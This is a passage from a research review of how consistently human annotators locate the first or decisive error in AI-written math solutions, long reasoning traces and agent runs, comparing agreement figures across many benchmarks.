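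Oversights are the easiest to recognize, because an annotator who sees a colleague's objection will usually accept it. Training and more time can reduce them. Clearer rules do little, as Dekoninck and colleagues found with their proof judges. More annotators help if someone reviews every objection, but a majority vote can miss more errors than a single annotator would. If each of three annotators has a 30 percent chance of noticing a subtle error, independently of the others, at least one will notice it 66 percent of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22 percent of the time.

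The remedy for an unclear rule is a clearer one. Adding annotators only gives a more precise estimate of how people read the old rule. Yeadon and colleagues wrote a clearer rule for exploration after their pilot. Training can then teach the new rule through worked examples, but it can't replace the rule, because trainers who answer the same question differently will pass that disagreement on to their trainees.

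Differences in standards are harder to remove. INSAIT tells graders to pass a proof that skips an easy step and to fail one that calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious. Two graders who know both instructions can still disagree about whether the existence of a minimum is obvious. A more specific rule, like the one about Wikipedia, can force agreement by fixing a convention. Selecting annotators can also produce agreement. Lightman and colleagues marked which steps were reasonable to label as incorrect in 30 test questions, then admitted only applicants who matched these labels at least 75 percent of the time. This screens out careless people as well as careful people with other standards. Removing either group raises agreement, so higher agreement isn't evidence that the chosen standard is right. Adding annotators can't settle whether it is right, but it can show how widely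 experts differ.

*ARBOR* (2026), a study of a program that flags reasoning failures in long traces, examines all twelve flagged steps that the first annotator had not confirmed. Three were the program's own parsing mistakes. Three depended on how the annotator defined the failure, and five on whether doubts that a model voiced while finishing its work counted as part of finishing. The twelfth was an abandoned attempt for which the model had given a true reason. So at least eight of the twelve were matters of interpretation, though this is the developers' own account of disagreements with their program.

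Annotators sometimes lack the information they need to decide. In the *ARBOR* study, they left eleven cases undecided because they could not tell whether an abandoned approach was still workable. After seeing the history of the approach and the program's check of it, they decided nine of the cases and agreed with the program on seven of those. The extra information helped them decide, but the program's verdict may also have influenced them.

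### Strict and lenient rules

People who favor strict rules argue that a gap can hide an error. For example, suppose a solver applies the method from the x + 4/x solution to 4x − x². The solver asserts that a minimum exists for x > 0, finds that the derivative is zero only at x = 2, and reports a minimum of 4. But 4 is the function's maximum, and it has no minimum. The error is the unproved claim that a minimum exists, which was harmless in the original solution because it was true.

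*Hard2Verify* describes two examples of gaps in proofs. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result after proving it for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a proof by cases that left out a branch. The human annotators caught both gaps, while an AI verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps.

A lenient rule would also catch the mistake about 4x − x², because the claim that a minimum exists is false, but only if the annotator checks the claim by doing the work the solution left out. Under a strict rule, the solution has to do that work. A lenient rule may also pass a proof with a missing case if the conclusion happens to be true. INSAIT gives graders another reason to be strict. The models had explicit instructions not to skip steps, so graders should assume that a model can't derive a step it calls trivial. That inference is much weaker for a solution written without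 such instructions.

The case for lenient rules is that all readable reasoning leaves things out. The one-line proof of step 2 skips some algebra that would make it harder to read. Without some limit on what counts as a gap, an annotator could find one in the first line of almost any solution, and the label would depend on the annotator's patience. Even the stricter projects accept some omissions. Checking everything also takes a long time. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution, and reviewers spent another 63.

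Every argument omits something, but some omissions are more serious than others. Step 2 skips most of the proof if the problem is to prove that 4 is the minimum, but most teachers would accept it if the problem only asks for the value. The rules could state what a solution to each problem has to prove, which would give some disagreements about rigor a definite answer.

A project could also avoid choosing between strict and lenient rules by recording the first false claim and the first unsupported claim separately, and noting whether each belongs to an abandoned attempt or affects the answer. For the x + 4/x solution, annotators would record a false claim at step 1, in an abandoned attempt, and a gap at step 2. Researchers could then apply either standard to the gap without asking the experts again. But to apply a rule that excuses step 1, they would also need to know about step 5, so annotators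 would have to read past the first error, which would make the task more expensive.

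## Agreement records from annotated AI solutions

Annotators who follow the same rules sometimes mark different steps as the first error, and several teams have published how often their annotators disagreed. Most of these records cover solutions of about five to twenty steps. The records are hard to compare because some measure matches between people who worked alone, while others measure approval by a reviewer who had seen the first person's label.

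### Early datasets

The early evidence comes mostly from easy problems. For their grade-school training data, Uesato and colleagues had a fifth of the solutions labeled twice. They discarded about 20 percent of the data by removing the work of annotators who often disagreed with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. To test the finished models, two raters read each of 2,000 solutions with correct final answers, 200 from each of ten models. The published error rates allow an estimate of how well these raters agreed. On average, at least one rater found an error in 13.6 percent of the solutions, and both did in 2.4 percent. Raw agreement was therefore about 89 percent, but kappa was only about 0.24 because errors were so rare that two raters would usually have matched by chance.

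*GRACE* (2023), a paper on steering a model toward correct reasoning steps, used the same definition of a major mistake and reported much higher agreement. Two annotators compared 100 solutions to math problems with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Their kappa was 0.93, so a single annotator labeled all 400 solutions in the study. One likely reason for the gap is that all 2,000 solutions in Uesato's study ended in the right answer, so the raters had no wrong answer to alert them to a mistake.

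Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels for PRM800K, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions after filtering, but their paper describes quality checks rather than agreement between labelers. The entry test required applicants to match the researchers on 75 percent of 30 items, but several steps of a solution could count as the error, so two applicants could choose different steps and both get full marks. With only 30 items, the test was also imprecise. Someone whose long-run match rate was 65 percent would still pass about one time in eight.

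Most of the labeling then ran in ten rounds, with 10 to 20 further test problems mixed into each. Lightman and colleagues used the results to remove labelers whose quality had slipped and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

The highest agreement figures come from people with no expertise. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset built from tasks whose mistakes were likely to be unambiguous. In one trace, a model has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Step 4 lists "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa". The order is right, but "hypochlorite" is missing, so step 4 is the first error.

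At least three annotators read each of the 300 traces per task, stopping at the first wrong step, and their majority label was used. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.979 for word sorting, 0.984 for multistep arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects. A program produced most of the labels for a fifth task. The word-sorting traces averaged 11.7 steps, so people can agree almost perfectly on the first error in a fairly long trace when each step is mechanical to check.

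### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues used much harder problems and published the most detailed record. Their doctoral-level experts had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. The experts didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but they reported hesitating over labels when they weren't sure what a correct solution would look like, which slowed them down and made the labels worse. The researchers therefore supplied reference solutions, but still told the experts to check each step of the model's own solution.

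Three experts labeled each solution. If all three gave the same answer, whether a step number or "no error", that became the label. Otherwise a fourth expert read the solution, and then a fifth if necessary, until three answers matched. If five experts produced no three matching answers, for example by splitting two, two and one, the researchers discarded the solution. They also discarded the solutions, fewer than 1 percent, in which the experts found no error but the final answer was wrong. In all, they discarded about 30 percent.

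The table gives the record for the solutions they kept. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are both at olympiad level.

| Source of problems | Average steps (erroneous / correct solutions) | First three experts agreed: erroneous | First three experts agreed: correct | Needed a fifth expert: erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 / 5.1 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 12.1% |
| MATH | 6.8 / 6.0 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 16.2% |
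| OlympiadBench | 8.9 / 8.7 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 / 7.4 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 26.6% |

The first row is perhaps the most surprising. The problems are for schoolchildren and the solutions are about five steps long, yet three mathematically trained experts with a worked solution initially disagreed on a third of the erroneous ones. This is probably because a step in a word problem mixes interpretation with arithmetic, so a misreading can begin in one sentence and only become visible in the next. That doesn't happen when the task is to sort words.

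Agreement is higher on correct solutions than on flawed ones in every row. Experts agree on a flawed solution only if they all notice an error and choose the same step, whereas they agree on a correct one if none of them finds an error. The solutions counted as correct may therefore include some that reach the right answer but contain an error all three experts overlooked.

### What the discarded solutions hide

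When each group is weighted by its size, the first three experts agreed on 54 percent of the erroneous solutions, 88 percent of the correct ones and 66 percent of all 3,400. These percentages exclude the solutions that caused the most disagreement, which the researchers discarded. If the 3,400 solutions are 70 percent of the total, the experts labeled about 4,860. The first three experts can't all have agreed on any of the discarded solutions, so the number of unanimous solutions stays at about 2,240, or 46 percent of everything the experts labeled.

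This is an estimate, since the discard rate is rounded. The result would be 49 percent at a discard rate of 25 percent and 43 percent at a rate of 35 percent. Annotators may have agreed unanimously on the few solutions discarded because of their final answers, but including those could add only about one percentage point.

Unanimity among three people is also a stricter test than agreement between two. The discard rule makes it possible to estimate how often two experts agree. Five experts form ten pairs. Two of those pairs match if the experts split two, two and one, and one pair matches if they split two, one, one and one. Counting pairs the same way for the solutions that needed four or five experts, and including the unanimous ones, suggests that two randomly chosen experts would agree on roughly 55 to 60 percent of everything labeled. This estimate assumes that the fourth and fifth experts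 were much like the first three.

The earlier formula for converting agreement into accuracy implies that each expert was right about 75 percent of the time. This estimate is too high because the solutions varied so much in difficulty.

Zheng and colleagues don't say which sources the discarded solutions came from, though they warn that some may have involved especially hard problems. If the discarded solutions were spread across the eight groups in the same proportions as those that needed a fifth expert, more than a third of them would be erroneous Omni-MATH solutions. The first three experts would then have agreed on about 27 percent of that group, instead of 47.8 percent. This distribution is a guess, but an even spread seems less likely.

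Some of the disagreement remains in the benchmark. For about a third of its labels, at least one expert who read the solution disagreed, and about 15 percent of the labels were backed by three of five experts. A critic that gives a dissenting expert's answer on one of those solutions gets no credit, even though two of five experts may have agreed with it.

### Independent labels and approved labels

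*Hard2Verify* used successive review to grade 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, 1,860 steps in all. One person graded each solution with the problem's official solution at hand, and three rounds of review followed. The project used 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and took over 500 hours. At 90 minutes of grading and 63 of review per solution, the total would be 510 hours, which suggests that the 63 minutes cover all three rounds, or about 21 minutes each. A reviewer could check someone's objection in that time, but probably could not work through an olympiad proof from the beginning.

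The paper describes the rounds as "independent agreement checks", but the reviewers were checking existing annotations. It reports the effort spent, not how often people who hadn't seen each other's labels would have matched. Reviewers can approve labels much more often than they would have matched them independently. Suppose an annotator is wrong on 20 of 100 traces, and a reviewer approves every correct label and three-quarters of the wrong ones. The reviewer approves 95 labels, of which 15 are wrong. If the same reviewer had labeled the traces alone and been as accurate as the annotator, the two would have agreed on only about 64.

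Review can still produce good labels. If two more reviewers of the same kind read the 100 labels and each corrects the mistakes they catch, about 8 labels end up wrong. A majority vote of three independent annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time would leave about 10 wrong or unsettled. A high approval rate is weak evidence of reliability, but the lack of an independent agreement figure doesn't mean the labels are bad.

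*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, falls somewhere between the two designs. Physicians read a piece of reasoning together with a system's annotation of its errors, and corrected the annotation where they thought it was wrong. Two physicians working separately gave the same label to 84.7 percent of 5,763 steps (kappa 0.69). If a physician accepted the system's annotation, it became that physician's label, so some of the agreement may come from both trusting the same system. The released labels went through a further check that the agreement figures don't include.

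*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports how well independent annotators agreed on whether a solution was correct, but not on where the error was. Two trained annotators labeled each of 2,000 solutions before an expert reviewed the labels. Their kappa was 0.87 for problems derived from GSM8K and 0.76 for problems derived from MATH, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 96 and 89 percent, given the share of erroneous solutions in each set.

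The annotators also labeled each erroneous solution with the type of the earliest error that invalidated it. If a solution sets up the wrong equation and later adds 5 + 5 + 2 to get 10, the right label is "logic" because the equation comes first. An annotator who missed the faulty equation would choose "computing", so agreement on the type partly reflects agreement on the location. But if a solution contains two logic errors, annotators can agree on "logic" while blaming different steps. Kappa for the three types ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 on the easier problems and from 0.70 to 0.81 on the harder ones.

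The selection of solutions probably raised agreement too. Liang and colleagues kept only solutions with at most one typical type of error, and excluded those with several independent errors that annotators couldn't reliably put in order. People would have had the most trouble agreeing where the first error was in the excluded solutions.

Annotators in the *LSR-Ben* project first labeled solutions independently, but the project reported their agreement after discussion. Annotators who disagreed could accept one another's labels or write rebuttals. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their own labels. The project kept solutions on which a majority agreed and discarded about 15 percent.

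All three annotators eventually agreed on most of the retained solutions, from 72.0 percent in mixed-form logical reasoning to 92.1 percent in inductive reasoning. The paper gives an overall figure of 76.4 percent, but its results by subject average 81 percent when weighted by the number of solutions. Including the discarded solutions lowers the 81 percent to about 69 percent of everything annotated. This is well above the 46 percent estimated for *ProcessBench*, but the published figures don't show how much of the agreement existed before the annotators read one another's arguments.

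| Project | How each item got its label | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | labelers who passed a test against researchers' labels | entry threshold only: 75% match with researchers |
| Tyen and colleagues | majority of at least three annotators | alpha of 0.979 to 0.998 |
| *GRACE* | one annotator, after a trial with two on 100 solutions | kappa of 0.93 on the first major mistake |
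| Zheng and colleagues | three matching answers from up to five experts | first three agreed on 47.8% to 95.9% of retained solutions, by group |
| *Hard2Verify* | one annotator, then three rounds of review | hours and rounds of review, no agreement rate |
| *MedPRMBench* | two physicians corrected a system's annotation, then a further check | kappa of 0.69 on individual steps |
| Liang and colleagues | two annotators, then expert review | kappa of 0.76 to 0.87 on correctness, 0.70 to 0.91 on error type |
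| *LSR-Ben* | three annotators, then two rounds of discussion | all three agreed on 72.0% to 92.1% of retained solutions, by subject |

### What raises and lowers agreement

Difficulty has the clearest effect on agreement. In *ProcessBench*, agreement on erroneous solutions falls by 19 points from grade-school problems to Omni-MATH, and agreement on correct ones falls by 16. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different task and different annotators.

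A correct final answer also seems to make people disagree about whether there is an error at all. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated arguments for testing oversight methods, two annotators agreed on 96.6 percent of 648 Python questions. On a related set of arguments that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, usually only one of the two found a flaw.

Longer traces should lower agreement even if each step is no harder to judge. If two annotators agree on 97 percent of individual steps, and their disagreements fall at random, they will agree on every step in 86 percent of five-step traces but only 54 percent of twenty-step traces. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of answers that combine several pieces of information, provides an example. Its two main annotators agreed at least 95 percent of the time on each yes-or-no question in the annotation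 form, but they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9 percent of the responses.

Within the range of five to twenty steps, though, length matters less than what the steps contain. Erroneous OlympiadBench solutions are slightly longer than those from Omni-MATH, but the experts agreed on them more often. In *LSR-Ben*, agreement generally falls as solutions get longer, but the mixed-form logic problems have both the shortest solutions, at 8.0 steps on average, and the lowest agreement. These problems can require several kinds of logical reasoning at once, so each step may be harder to judge.

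There is less evidence on how reference solutions affect agreement. The experts who worked for Zheng and colleagues said they hesitated without them, which is a good reason to supply them, but the researchers didn't publish agreement figures with and without them. A shared reference could also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, if annotators treat the first departure from it as the first error. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions because of this kind of bias, but they published no agreement rate that would show the effect of that choice.

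Comparing projects is a poor way to judge the effect of training. Annotators without expertise produced the highest agreement and mathematicians some of the lowest, probably because researchers hire mathematicians for problems on which anyone would disagree. Several projects also dropped annotators who did badly. Liang and colleagues, for instance, excluded the work of anyone whose accuracy against the final labels was below 90 percent. If they calculated kappa after removing that work, the published values cover only the more consistent annotators. To measure how much training helps, researchers would have to give the same solutions and rules to trained and untrained annotators of similar mathematical ability, and publish both groups' agreement as calculated before removing anyone.

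## Agreement on very long traces and agent runs

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer, and an AI agent may take hundreds of actions. An annotator can easily lose track of a trace that long. The model also has more chances to correct a mistake, so the first error may no longer be the right one to mark.

### Long chains of thought

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, with human labels. The solutions average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments), and the longest has more than 13,000. Splitting the text at every blank line gave too many steps for people to review one by one, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections that each covered one subtask, with an average of 16 sections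 per solution.

Annotators judged every section instead of stopping at the first error. When a section contained an error, they recorded its first faulty step, explained the error, and corrected it. Automated checks had already picked out solutions that were probably wrong, so the annotators could expect to find errors.

Each solution had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. The work cost about $15 per solution. Three groups of annotators divided the dataset, with some overlap. Using the overlap, He and colleagues measured consistency and ordered revisions when it was too low. They published neither the consistency rate nor the minimum they required, so outsiders can't tell how often the annotators agreed on the first error.

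*ARBOR* describes a problem that adding reviewers would not solve. Its researchers wanted to know when a model gives up on an approach that could still have worked, but the text rarely showed this. They used logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems, for which a program can calculate whether a correct solution was still reachable. Even with the program's record of the abandoned approach, the four annotators confirmed only 32 percent of the steps that the program had flagged as giving up too early, compared with 78 percent of those it had flagged as unsupported deductions. Either the program was often wrong or people can't judge reachability even with help, and these figures don't show which.

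Annotators often can't tell from the trace whether a model gave up too early, so a rule that counts this as an error is hard to apply. False statements and invalid inferences are easier to mark because the evidence is usually in the text.

### Errors that the model repairs

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, studied how many mistakes a failed agent run contains and what becomes of them. Three computer science undergraduates read 50 failed runs, 1,373 steps in all, and marked every step they judged wrong. A step counted as an error only if all three marked it and cited evidence. By this standard, the runs contained 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run.

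Each run already had a label for its decisive error. Of the other 331 errors, agents later repaired 62 percent, and 31 percent persisted to the end. The remaining 7 percent were never repaired but did no harm. In one case, an agent counted four search results as two, but nothing it did later depended on the number. Including the decisive errors, which the agents did not repair, lowers the repair rate to 54 percent.

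Models that reason without outside feedback seem to do worse than agents, which can notice a mistake when a command fails or a search returns something unexpected. In the *ARBOR* traces, the model's own checks seldom caught a step that its earlier results didn't support. He and colleagues found that about 68 percent of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work were useless.

Annotators agreed less on an error's later effect (kappa 0.38) than on whether a step was wrong (kappa 0.54). The 0.38 is also hard to reconcile with the published counts. Qi and colleagues say they kept a label for later effect only when all three annotators agreed, yet all 331 errors have one. With these proportions, a kappa of 0.38 implies that all three agreed on only about half of the errors. The 62 percent is therefore a rough estimate.

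### First error or decisive error

Qi and colleagues describe one run in which an airline's AI agent helps a customer who wants to change flights and might upgrade to business class on a budget of $200. At step 9 the agent ignores the departure times the customer asked for but still finds a suitable flight. At step 13 it leaves out a $30 insurance fee. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although every flight in a reservation must be in the same cabin. Its payments then fail repeatedly, and it transfers the customer to a human. The researchers' error-finding program puts the first error at step 9, while the human annotators marked step 25 as decisive.

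Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose replacement could have made the run succeed. Qi et al. and Wang et al. both adopted this definition.

Taken literally, the definition would nearly always pick step 1, even if that step contained no error, because almost any failed run might have succeeded if its first step had stated the right plan. Both projects avoid this by requiring the marked step to contain an error. Annotators still have to judge what would have happened if the agent had got that step right. In the airline run, the agent might have told the customer that no upgrade fitted the budget, or it might have made a different mistake two steps later. Qi's version of the definition removes this uncertainty by assuming that the rest of the run would have gone correctly, but that assumption also makes it easier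 for an early mistake to count as decisive.

Wang and colleagues took 30 of their 102 failed coding runs and tested whether correcting the marked step would make them succeed. Annotators rewrote the step without consulting the reference solution, and the agent continued from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that fixing the marked step was enough, but not that it was the earliest step where a fix would have worked. The researchers didn't try corrections at other steps, and a correct diagnosis inserted a few steps later might have rescued the same runs.

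A travel-planning run in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such a test. The agent mistakes the nightly prices of five properties for the cost of two nights, all in a single message that the log divides into steps 73 to 77. The reference label is step 73, although the property the agent eventually chooses is in step 74. The mistake puts the trip over budget, but the official evaluation never ran the budget check. It had also recorded other failures, so correct prices alone might not have made the run succeed.

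Such cases make it risky to treat one step as the only right answer. Qi et al. and Zhang et al. both scored automated methods against the published Who&When labels without having people relabel the runs. In MP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that Zhang et al. describe, several plausible steps can instead count as the cause of a failure.

The first error is a simpler target because an annotator can usually judge a step from what came before it. It also exists in runs that succeed despite faulty reasoning, whereas a decisive error requires a failed run. A live monitor also has to react before anyone knows whether the agent will correct itself. Fan and colleagues point out that some actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, are hard to undo.

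The argument against focusing on the first error is that it is often unimportant in a long run. If a run has 7.6 errors and the decisive one is equally likely to be any of them, it comes first only about one time in eight. Fixing step 9 of the airline run would not have solved the customer's problem. Labeling every step after the first error as wrong is also a problem when a later step corrects the error, because it would teach a reward model to penalize the correction.

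One alternative for training is to label how an error spreads and where it stops, as Fan and colleagues do. They tested their rule by having AI judges pick the best of eight attempts at each task. Without the rule, the success rate of the chosen attempts fell from 64.2 to 50.9 percent with one judge and from 58.5 to 52.8 percent with another, but rose from 49.1 to 52.8 percent with a third. All of these scores are multiples of 1/53, so there were probably 53 tasks, and the largest change was seven of them.

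A monitor needs to find the first error, while a developer fixing an agent needs to find the decisive one. Annotators could mark the first error and record whether the agent repaired it, which takes more reading but doesn't require them to imagine a different run. The kappa of 0.38 suggests that the repair record would be less reliable than the first-error label.

### Agreement on agent runs

Published agreement figures for agent runs range from 40 to 91 percent. In every project in the table, annotators labeled runs separately before anyone settled their disagreements.

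| Project | Runs | Average steps | What annotators marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 tool-use runs | 8.5 | every step | 89.1%, kappa 0.77 |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 customer-service runs | 29 | decisive error | 91.2%, kappa 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues | 102 coding runs | about 50 | decisive error | kappa 0.78 |
| Qi and colleagues | 86 coding runs | 120 | decisive error | 66.7%, kappa 0.674 |
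| Zhang and colleagues | 294 runs of several kinds | 156 (whole benchmark) | decisive error | 40.3% |

Agreement on the decisive error generally falls as runs get longer, but the projects also selected their runs differently. Wang and colleagues began with 500 failed runs and removed those with unclear tasks or unfair tests, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 that failed exactly one test, because several failing tests may reflect several separate mistakes. The kappa of 0.78 was therefore measured on runs chosen because they were likely to have a single cause of failure.

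Qi and colleagues had three annotators label 110 coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two chose the same step. The published figures cover only those 86. Including the other 24, on which no two annotators agreed, lowers pairwise agreement from 66.7 to 52 percent. The published kappa of 0.674 must be wrong or come from a different calculation, because kappa can't exceed the raw agreement it is calculated from.

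Qi's annotators also saw the official test results and the step that each of three language models had identified as the error. On the coding runs, GPT-5.4's suggestion matched the final human label 55.8 percent of the time. Without the test details, the same model matched the label only 10.5 percent of the time. The test details probably explain part of this difference, but annotators may also have followed the suggestions.

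Fan and colleagues checked for this kind of influence. Their annotators had also seen labels from three models, so a separate group relabeled 100 runs without seeing them. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.1 percent of steps, while the original annotators had matched each other on 89.1 percent. They conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The five-point drop is small, but modest influence would also produce a drop of about that size.

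LongRCA Bench has the longest runs and the lowest agreement. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labeled failed runs from five sources, including coding, travel planning and web browsing. They named the agent role responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error first appeared. The 294 runs with more than one annotation give 310 pairs of labels. Annotators agreed on the role in 66.1 percent of pairs and on the step in 40.3 percent.

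Few of these disagreements were small. Counting choices within five steps of each other as agreement raises agreement only to 50.3 percent, and 38.1 percent of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators who blamed the same role chose the same step 59 percent of the time, while those who blamed different roles did so only 4 percent of the time. In more than half of the disagreements about the step, annotators also disagreed about which role was at fault.

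Annotators for LongRCA Bench typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. The average run contains about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, so finishing it in that time would mean reading more than 750 words a minute. Annotators probably skimmed much of it, using summaries that a language model had written without indicating where the error was. Their limited time to search may explain some of the disagreement between them.

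A trial on 100 other runs supports this explanation. In it, the same pool of annotators agreed on the exact step only 24.7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then improved the guidance on navigating a run, searching for the cause and recording evidence, but left the definition of the error unchanged. Agreement later rose to 40.3 percent, which suggests that people had been missing things, although the runs were different and the annotators had more practice.

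Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final review covered every run. But 747 of the 1,041 runs labeled after the trial had only one annotator, so the reviewers had no second label to compare for those runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement figures don't measure the accuracy of the final labels.

### Agreement on steps and agreement on a position

The 89.1 percent agreement that Fan and colleagues report is not comparable with the 40.3 percent from LongRCA Bench, because the higher figure counts each step as a separate item, which inflates agreement. Having annotators label every step that an error affects inflates it in the same way. If an error spreads to the end of a 50-step run, and one annotator thinks it began at step 20 while another thinks it began at step 25, they still agree on 45 steps, or 90 percent.

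The rate of agreement on individual steps therefore doesn't determine how often annotators agree on a whole run. Fan's annotators disagreed on about 930 of 8,509 steps. If those disagreements were spread across as many of the 1,000 runs as possible, the annotators gave identical labels to only about 7 percent of runs. If they were concentrated in runs of average length where the annotators disagreed on every step, the figure is about 89 percent. Agreement on the first error could be higher in either case, because some disagreements are only about whether a step was useful or neutral.

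The best AI judge that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6 percent of steps but found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8 percent of runs. People may show a similar gap, but the human figure covers only steps.

### Rescoring with one annotator's labels

Labels this uncertain may still be good enough to compare automated methods. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 294 runs that had more than one annotation, using six methods for finding the decisive error. They drew one annotator's label at random for each run, scored all six methods against those labels, and repeated this 10,000 times.

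The paper's own method, RCTA, had the most exact matches in every draw, and the order of all six methods stayed the same in 98.4 percent of draws. When a prediction within five steps also counted as correct, RCTA still led in 99.7 percent of draws, but the full order stayed the same in only 72.2 percent. Three of the weaker methods scored between 13.6 and 15.6 percent on this measure, so a few different labels were enough to reorder them.

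Disputed labels can therefore identify a clear leader even when they can't rank methods with similar scores. The test can't detect mistakes that the annotators share, because every draw uses labels from the same group of students. Every draw also uses the same 294 runs, so the test can't show whether RCTA would lead on other runs.

The test also gives a fairer standard for judging the scores than a maximum of 100 percent. Two human annotators matched each other only 40.3 percent of the time on these runs, so a method that scored about 40 percent would agree with an annotator as often as a second annotator does. RCTA matched a randomly drawn human label 23.5 percent of the time on average.

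## Studies that ask both whether a solution fails and where

Low agreement on the position of an error could mean that annotators disagree about whether there is an error at all. To check this, researchers have to ask the same people both questions about the same trace. They can't compare one project's detection rate with another's localization rate, because the traces, rules and annotators all differ. Dekoninck and colleagues, for example, measured 90.4 percent agreement on whether competition proofs were correct but didn't ask for the first error.

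### Physics solutions labeled both ways

The most direct comparison comes from Yeadon and colleagues. They started with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that AI systems still often get wrong. They kept text-only questions with a single exact answer and removed those that tested recall instead of reasoning, which left 99. They used nine of these in a pilot and later dropped 11 more, including one about metal fatigue whose answer depended on which of two standard values the solver assumed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked through the remaining 79 in numbered steps, and the researchers inserted no errors of their own.

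For the pilot, the lead author labeled nine traces from three questions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labeled 18 traces from the other six questions. In the main study, the researchers compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two AI models.

| Agreement on | Pilot: pairs of annotators | Main study: physicists and AI debate |
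|---|---|---|
| whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| whether the trace contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| the exact step of the first error | 43.4% | 51.4%, where both named a step |
| the first error within one step | 64.3% | not reported |

Annotators in the pilot agreed on whether a trace contained an error 85.9 percent of the time, but they agreed on the step 43.4 percent of the time. It isn't clear whether the second figure covers all pairs of annotators, including those who agreed that there was no error, or only pairs who both named a step. If it covers all pairs, those who both found an error chose the same step at most 51 percent of the time (0.434/0.859). If it covers only pairs who both named a step, they chose the same one 43.4 percent of the time.

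Guessing inflates the detection figure more than the location figure, because detection has only two possible answers. If 45 percent of the pilot traces were flawed, as in the main study, 85.9 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72. The earlier correction for ten-step traces lowered the 0.434 to 0.37, so chance does not explain the whole gap. But the pilot covers six questions in one field, and its 18 traces and six annotators give up to 270 pairs of labels that are far from independent.

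The main study contains almost no comparisons between human annotators. The physicists returned 204 annotations of 198 traces, so at most six traces had a second human label. After some questions were dropped, 174 of the remaining 237 traces had a human label. For the AI labels, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated every trace, GPT-5.5 argued against the annotation, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also annotated each trace separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading both annotations and the exchange.

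When a physicist and the AI debate both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for random choices. Corrected for chance, their agreement is

(0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) = 0.43

This is probably a little high, since the 15.1 percent treats every step as an equally likely choice.

The 51.4 percent also seems to rest on few traces. The physicist, the AI debate and the final reference standard all gave the same step in 19 traces. If the final standard kept every step on which the physicist and the debate agreed, 51.4 percent is 19 of the 37 traces in which both found an error, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. In another 36 traces, only one of them found an error. By this count, they agreed on the step in 19 of the 73 traces in which at least one found an error, or 26 percent.

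The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing whether a proposed label came from a physicist or the AI debate. The author also consulted newer AI models while doing this. Hiding the source prevents favoritism toward either side, but it doesn't replace a second adjudicator, which the study lacked.

The author decided 42 of the 237 labels by adjudication. These include 16 of the 24 labels for traces with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and only 26 of the other 213. The labels for correct answers with flawed reasoning therefore depend heavily on one person's judgment.

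### Regrading research-level proofs

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) has 77 problems, including 23 open research questions, that research mathematicians wrote in their own fields. Each problem's author scores AI-written proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the end result is correct and whether the proof contains incorrect logic. These answers describe the kind of error a proof contains, but graders don't name the step where it occurs.

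To test the grading, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. They agreed on the end result 93.7 percent of the time, but on whether the logic was incorrect only 66.7 percent of the time. If they saw incorrect logic in 42 percent of the answers, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in the main evaluation, then 66.7 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.32. Both agreement rates leave out comparisons in which either grader chose "not sure", so they probably exclude some of the hardest cases.

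Graders gave the same overall progress score 56.2 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Their scores were within one point of each other 89.6 percent of the time, but on a four-point scale, two people choosing scores at random would be that close 62.5 percent of the time.

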